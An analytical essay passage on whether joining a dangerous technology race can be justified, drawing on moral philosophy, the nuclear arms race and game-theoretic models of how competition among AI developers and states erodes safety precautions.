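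Glover thought it was little help to ask the engineer what would happen if everyone did the same. She can describe what she is doing as "joining when someone just as qualified would otherwise join," and if everyone did that, the result would be the same as before. Asking the question without considering what other people will really do can also lead to terrible decisions. A country facing a nuclear-armed enemy might ask what would happen if every country disarmed, like the answer, and disarm alone.

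Glover argued against Williams that people who keep their hands clean often leave others to suffer for it. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her only good deed was giving an onion to a beggar, and an angel tries to pull her out with that onion. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks. The story fits someone who could clearly save others and refuses to. It fits George less well, since nobody can say whom he would save by doing harmful research slowly.

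### When both rivals build

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the difference each one made, neither harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

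Parfit's principle applies more clearly to a race than to George's case. If George takes the job, the keener chemist does no weapons research, so it is hard to say that the two have harmed anyone together. Two countries that both build a dangerous technology are much more like the two shooters. Each can say that the other would have created the danger anyway, but by Parfit's principle both may still be acting wrongly.

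George's laboratory also has only one vacancy, so by filling it he keeps the keener man out. A country that joins a race usually keeps nobody out. Suppose a careful country's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's project has a 15 percent chance. If only the rival builds, the risk is 15 percent. If both build, and the two dangers are independent, the risk is 23.5 percent. The careful country lowers the total risk only if finishing first gives it at least a 63 percent chance of stopping the rival's project in time. The numbers are invented, but they show that being more careful than a rival is not enough to lower the risk. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage will be more hopeful about stopping the rival, so the argument partly depends on how large that advantage would be.

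A scientist has the most freedom to refuse. On Williams's view, she can refuse because the work goes against her deepest convictions, whatever her replacement would do. Glover would want her to compare all the consequences of each choice, including what else she could work on and who might follow her. On Parfit's view, joining may be wrong if she and the other qualified scientists could prevent the harm by all refusing, and she knows that enough of them will join to cause it.

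A firm that joins a race usually adds a competitor instead of replacing one. Google kept going after OpenAI joined. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some of OpenAI's researchers then became alarmed at its pace and left to found Anthropic. Worry about one leading company thus helped to produce three. A company that joins to be the careful one also attracts money and talent to the field and shows its rivals what works. Glover would weigh these effects against any safety research that the others adopted and any good laws that the company helped to pass. Under Parfit's principle, the question would be whether the companies are together creating a danger that they could avoid by all stopping. Williams offers a firm little guidance, though he might help its employees.

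States have the weakest case for holding back on grounds of integrity, because their citizens would bear the consequences. Parfit's principle implies that two racing states may both be acting wrongly, but it does not make it safe for either to stop alone. Under Glover's method, each state should find out how its rival would react. Unlike George, states can also negotiate with whoever would replace them.

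### The German bomb

The replacement argument was reasonable when scientists first applied it to the atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by the next autumn the German army had a uranium project. Germany also controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. Many of the scientists who joined the Allied effort were refugees from Europe, and some had worked with the German physicists and knew how good they were.

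In early 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The German project had about 70 scientists at its height. The Manhattan Project, which the American army took over that year, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team managed in Chicago in December 1942.

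The Allies kept racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany for more than two and a half years after Germany had almost given up. They began to learn this in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for signs of a German bomb, reached Strasbourg. There they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the German project's leading physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one.

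The physicist Joseph Rotblat moved from Poland to Britain before the war and joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. He worked on the bomb because he thought that only the threat of an Allied one could stop Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few were afraid for their careers.

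The Manhattan Project's scientists had joined to protect the world from a German bomb. By the time they learned that Germany did not have one, they had other reasons to finish. Saving lives in the war against Japan was a serious reason, but it was separate from the argument that others would build the bomb if they did not, since fear of a Japanese bomb was not what kept the project going. People who join a dangerous project because of a rival would do well to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave.

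Work on the bomb continued without Rotblat, as he must have known it would. He turned to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In 1995 he and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize. His career supports Glover's point about side effects, because asking only whether Los Alamos could replace him would have missed nearly everything his refusal made possible. Glover also noted that judging an act is different from judging a person, so one can admire Rotblat and still think that those who stayed were right.

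### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, underestimating how soon it would have an atomic bomb. In 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, about four years earlier than that.

American restraint might have delayed the Soviet bomb. Stalin greatly expanded his project after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and Soviet spies supplied the American design that his scientists copied. But the project had started by 1943, and Stalin is unlikely to have abandoned the idea for good.

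After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised him against a crash program. In January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The Americans exploded their first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller weapon with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

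Truman was probably right about Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But that does not mean Truman had no choice. Oppenheimer's committee thought that the large American stock of ordinary atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which suggests that a country may be able to protect itself from a weapon without building the same one.

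The missile gap was another false alarm. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it put the first satellite into orbit with the same kind of rocket. Within a year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

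By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number seems to have been four. The United States already had dozens of ICBMs and at least 80 missiles on submarines, so the missile gap was in its favor.

The better estimate did not end the buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the Americans did. The Americans had responded to a Soviet lead that did not exist by building a lead of their own, which must have made it harder for the Soviets to accept being behind. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

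### What China wants from AI

The replacement argument for AI is usually about China, and there is plenty of evidence of its ambition. In 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion, in AI. In 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI, and its chief executive described superintelligence as the goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI.

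China also has technical strength. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) reported that China accounted for over 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings, though the United States still dominated the most cited research. Patent counts measure how active a country is better than how good its inventions are, but Huawei had built a chip that the university considered comparable to the best American ones, despite American limits on what China could buy. A country with this much money and skill could clearly build advanced AI if it wanted to.

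It is less clear that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. Its main strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, partly to support the economy as the population ages. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit countries when they are widely used. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body and experience of the physical world.

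Official plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and Roosevelt's speeches did not reveal the Manhattan Project. The allocation of chips is better evidence. A serious national attempt at AGI would probably require the Chinese government to gather the country's scarce advanced chips into one project, and it has not done so. Chinese developers also have far less money than their American competitors. Even Alibaba's spending, though enormous, is not exceptional by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

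Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China is behaving quite as the superpowers did in the nuclear arms race. There is less secrecy, and the United States has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. This may be changing, since China has told its leading AI experts to avoid traveling to the United States over security concerns.

Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

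Warnings about losing control of superintelligence could slow a race or speed it up. A government that fears losing control has a reason to hold back and to want other countries to do the same. But a government that takes the danger seriously must also believe that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, which could be a reason to race for it. Aschenbrenner expected China to race in earnest once its leaders understood how powerful it would be.

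Even if China is not racing, Chinese companies might still build AGI a few years after American ones, so "others will build it" could be true. Holding back would still gain those few years, which is a long time for safety research that has to keep up with models that change every few months.

An American company's nearest rivals are also American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the race to AGI as mainly a contest between companies based in the United States. If OpenAI stopped, Google and Anthropic would continue regardless of what China did. Congress could slow all three at once, but it couldn't do the same to a Chinese company.

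### How talk of a race can start one

American technology companies have done a lot to spread the idea of a race with China. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the companies used it to seek looser regulation, military contracts and limits on chip exports. One of the co-authors also gave many of the examples in the publication *Transformer*. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

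The companies have kept making the argument. When the White House asked for advice on its 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri found that Google and Anthropic also wrote to the government about competition with other countries. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to set up a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

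People can use the race to support opposing policies. Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter limits on selling chips to China because he fears that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and each position suits the interests of the company behind it.

The companies may still be sincere and right, even though they have something to gain. Weapons makers would have had the same motive to warn about the Soviet Union in 1949, and the warning would have been correct. But the companies know more about AI than the officials they advise, and Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had inside information and something to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat. Officials should therefore check the companies' claims against other evidence about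 China.

Exaggerated claims can also come true because people believe them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a healthy bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and all take out their money. Glover's spirals work in much the same way. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the risks of race talk separately from those of a race itself. They worried that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

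On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures, a country whose racing would provoke its rival should hold back unless it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race anyway. Suppose Chinese officials put that chance at one-half, then read the American AI plan of 2025, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. If they raise their estimate to three-quarters, racing becomes their better choice, although neither country has built anything new.

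There is a little evidence that talk has this effect. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one conversation, but it is what we would expect if the talk were doing harm.

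Each side can also say that the other started it. In May 2017, a program from Google's DeepMind beat the world's best player of Go, an ancient Chinese board game, in a match in China. Two months later, the Chinese government published its AI plan. American defense contractors and think tanks took the plan as a challenge, and some compared it to the space race.

Friendlier speeches alone would not undo this. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 they came to focus on China. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions probably slowed Chinese AI companies, but they also gave China a strong reason to make better chips of its own. If China does race to AGI, the Americans who said it was racing all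 along will seem to have been right, and it will be very hard to tell how much they helped cause it.

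## How competition lowers safety in the models

Economists and political scientists study what makes a race more or less dangerous using models in which each competitor chooses how much care to take. A payoff table with two choices can show why rivals hurry, but these models can also show how much care they give up. Researchers disagree on some policy questions, such as whether rivals should know how far along the others are.

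Several of these models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper is about AI, but its model fits any race in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building the technology. Capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

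In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory, as "Better dead than Red" does if taken literally.

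Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so how much it helps depends on the maximum capability, µ. If µ is 10, that point raises a team's chance of beating one fully careful rival from 50 percent to about 60 percent, whereas if µ is 0.5, it guarantees a win.

### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams face the same problem, so they choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n.

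If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore d × se/µ. The team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases cutting safety makes it more likely to cause a disaster, by d, so the expected loss is d/n.

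At the Nash equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, and therefore:

s = µ/(en)

Safety can't go above 1, so the teams take every precaution if µ is at least en. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but four teams choose a safety of one-half, which makes disaster as likely as success. Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals because each is less likely to win, so its own precautions matter less often, while a little extra speed is worth as much as before. If the four teams' enmity fell to 0.5, they would choose complete safety.

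### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team cuts its precautions to keep a chance of winning, while a strong team can take more. A team with capability x sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster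 is 70 percent.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

The middle column is easy to check. When µ is 2, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3. With e = 1, it sets its safety at half its capability, or 2/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance of disaster. When µ is 1, the stronger team's average capability is 2/3. With e = 0.5, it sets its safety at two-thirds of its capability, or 4/9, which leaves a 5/9 chance of disaster.

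When enmity is high, openness is the most dangerous condition, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and under openness some leaders know they have that lead. Private knowledge is more dangerous in this case, because even the strongest possible team can't be sure enough of winning to take every precaution.

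Ignorance is safest in both cases, but it would be hard to use as a policy. Teams would have to be ignorant even of their own abilities, and they can't forget what they have already learned. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

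Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

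### Races that depend on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, but in real races a worse laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in score greatly improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time when their measure of decisiveness is 1, and 88 percent when it is 10.

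More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state drops raises its chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also partly determines whether openness is safer than private knowledge. With open information, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm from openness outweighs the benefit only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes about 6.

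They think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began to hide their work and their government spent far more on it. This fits the model, but Europe had also gone to war in the meantime, and growing enmity would explain the secrecy about equally well.

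Their account of the missile gap is less convincing, because the United States kept building missiles even after learning that it was well ahead. They suggest that it built so many because it wrongly believed it was far behind, and that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. South Africa is a better example of what secrecy can prevent. It had six nuclear bombs by 1990, and its rivals did not hurry to match it because they did not know how far it had got.

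Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's care partly benefits its rival. In another case, one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other. The more careful state lowers its safety in response, so a cautious democracy might not stay cautious while racing a reckless dictatorship.

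### When the country behind gambles

The models described so far have a single round, so states cannot choose to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of finishing first, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that keeps learning will eventually be able to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

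In this model, a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the country behind has a crude version of the technology with a fair chance of working, it will use that version at once, because waiting probably means losing. The danger falls if it catches up, since it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or if the crude version is unlikely to work, the country behind waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

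Stafford and colleagues compare a technology race to a foot race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning without cheating, and runners far behind give up. The greater concern is a runner just far enough behind to need a shortcut to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory experiment with paired players, suggests the same.

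This complicates policies that try to hold a rival back, such as the American limits on selling chips to China. A very large lead might persuade the rival to stop competing, but a moderate one might make it desperate, and nobody knows in advance which the policy will produce. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide which country to help or hinder. They have more confidence in reducing enmity, which never makes the race in their model more dangerous.

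Safety research can also backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version whenever each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on waiting or using less powerful versions. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent can therefore make disaster more likely overall, because the states start using the most powerful version, which they had avoided. Further reductions in risk then make the race safer.

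Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because he is wearing a seat belt. Because of this effect, it makes sense to ask how rivals will respond to a safety improvement, especially a small one. Improvements are still worth looking for, since states with high enmity may already be using the dangerous version.

### When a safety rule helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that if competition makes all developers careless, whether a law should require care depends on how dangerous carelessness is. The paper models a large group of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well.

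In a short race where the final prize matters far more than any income along the way, careless developers might work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but risk losing everything they have gained in a disaster. If everyone is careless, they all collect prizes 1.5 times as fast, provided they avoid disaster. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful when 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is less than 1, which means the risk of disaster is above 33 percent.

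Two careful developers split the prize, as do two careless ones, but a careless developer gets all of it against a careful rival. Careless developers also get the prize 1.5 times as fast if there is no disaster. When careful and careless rivals are equally common, a developer does better by being careless until the risk of disaster passes 78 percent.

Between 33 and 78 percent, developers become careless and all end up worse off, so a rule can help them. Above 78 percent, they are careful without one. Below 33 percent, a rule slows them down and does them more harm than good. In a long race, where the final prize is too distant to matter much, careful developers do better than in a short one, and Han and colleagues find cases in which a regulator should encourage more risk.

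But "worse off" here refers only to the developers. A 30 percent chance of disaster might be a reasonable gamble for a company that could lose only its own gains, but a terrible one if the disaster could also poison a city. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when the competitors share the damage, though they still leave out harm to people outside the race. A regulator who counted that harm would want a rule at much lower levels of risk.

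In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), unsafe development is much less common when a few developers compete with many others than when every developer has the same number of rivals. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by influencing the few companies with many rivals.

### Racing or pacing

Companies that watch each other for years can respond to what their rivals do, which may let them hold back without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would choose pacing, or developing a technology more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

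Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. This safety threshold advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, tends to rise as the leader gets further past the threshold.

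A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as attractive as the changing one does. What the firms do depends on how large it is:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
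|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | From 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The cutoffs are the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. A racing firm covers 1 − g more ground per unit of time than a pacing one. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer racing to pacing when the hazard is lower than that. If one firm paces while its rival races regardless, the pacing firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a leading firm at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, although its rival never does.

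Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then finds that the rival is still racing. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms then gain less by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. More patient firms are also more willing to pace. But firms that could pace do not always do so. If safety research starts too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting for it and keeps racing.

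The firms count a disaster only as the loss of their future profits. When they find the hazard too low to justify pacing, they may therefore race in conditions that everyone else would find far too dangerous.

### Hidden progress

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a rival cannot see a firm's newest work. If a firm secretly races through a six-month delay while safety advances at half the firm's speed, it gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before anyone can respond. Pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but only a short enough delay when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short delay. Firms may therefore gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, see their unreleased models.

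Quicker information does not always help, but it can when firms cannot restart after stopping, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

In another version of the model, each firm suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster news can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, and both may wait. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when news travels faster still.

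Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, while Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal their unreleased work. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and cannot later reward a rival's restraint or respond to its haste, so learning that the rival is close can only frighten them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both. Governments would find it hard to get the benefit of disclosure without the harm, since an inspector who confirms that a rival has slowed down will usually also find out how close it is.

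### The prize and the shared hazard

Competitors might race because they want the prize or because they ignore part of the danger they create for others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

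When the companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When they are all bound by the single limit that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

One cause of the difference is the contest for the prize. A company that speeds up improves its chance of becoming the market leader only by reducing its rivals' chances. The other cause is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A company that speeds up considers the danger to its own future but not the danger to the other two, so it counts only a third of the harm to the industry.

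Gan measures both effects by how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. For small dangers, the total hazard is about equal to the chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for getting the rewards a month later. Ignoring the danger to the others raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the contest adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. A racing company would therefore reject a month's delay that cut the hazard by 5 points, although the three companies together would accept it.

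How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, most of the way to the 6 percent under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it only to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the rest of the drop to 6 percent. The two causes multiply each other's effects, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm will take larger risks for the same prize.

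More companies make the race faster here too. With two companies, the race takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, it takes less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81 percent.

Restraint by one company helps, but not much. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 35. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Spending more on safety without limiting speed also has a limited effect. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 percent to 25, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the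 race as fast as before.

In a race between countries, restraint by one side can make catastrophe more likely. A companion paper on international agreements, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a leading country that slows down whenever its own hazard reaches a ceiling. With no rival, this policy would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent. With a rival that keeps racing, the same policy raises the worldwide chance from 80 percent to 97 percent. A steadier slowdown that keeps the leader ahead lowers the worldwide chance to 57 percent. A country that plans to slow down alone therefore needs to know how far ahead it is, and the earlier false alarms about German and Soviet weapons suggest that it may not know.

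Gan's most surprising result is that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone forcing them to, if they all published their discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so it would have no reason to do more than the group as a whole would want. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness is more limited: teams learn how capable their rivals are but do not share what makes them capable.

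Getting companies to publish all their research promptly would be hard. A company that published a few months late would have a head start, and one that kept some research private would still have its earlier reasons to hurry. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this part of the model, could also read the publications.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan takes the 18-month length of the race, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then makes the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it cannot be used to confirm that the real contest is that strong.

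Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75 percent at full speed | 25 percent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Computing power for capability research under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hazard reduction a racing company wants for a month's delay | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Contest's share of the added danger, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

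Racing is still much more dangerous than the common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average. If the assumed danger is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, would make the companies choose the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a race at full speed, so they don't refute the model, but they show how much it depends on a pessimistic starting assumption.

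The common rule is extreme. It would cut capability research to less than a thousandth of the companies' computing power for nearly six years, and it is hard to imagine a government imposing that. If the rule could delay the technology by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, which is much lower than 75 percent but still not safe. The rule also maximizes the companies' profits, without counting the interests of customers who would wait longer for better AI or of everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

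### What the models cannot show

Nearly all these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. In Armstrong's model, a team that chooses complete safety loses one point from its score, and in Gan's, companies take computing power for safety from other uses. But precautions can also save time. The Soviet Union never test-fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket on the ground, and all four launches failed. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the best design for winning may sometimes be the safer one in some respects. If a company can't sell an AI system that ignores instructions, competition will make it do at least some safety work. The models apply best to precautions that protect other people but do little to improve the product.

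The models of international races also treat each state as a single decision-maker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, has two main players, the United States and China. Real governments contain people who want different things and don't always control one another. Stafford and colleagues themselves describe how President Eisenhower allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, knowing that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war. A state's enmity is also not a fixed number, because it can change when different people take charge.

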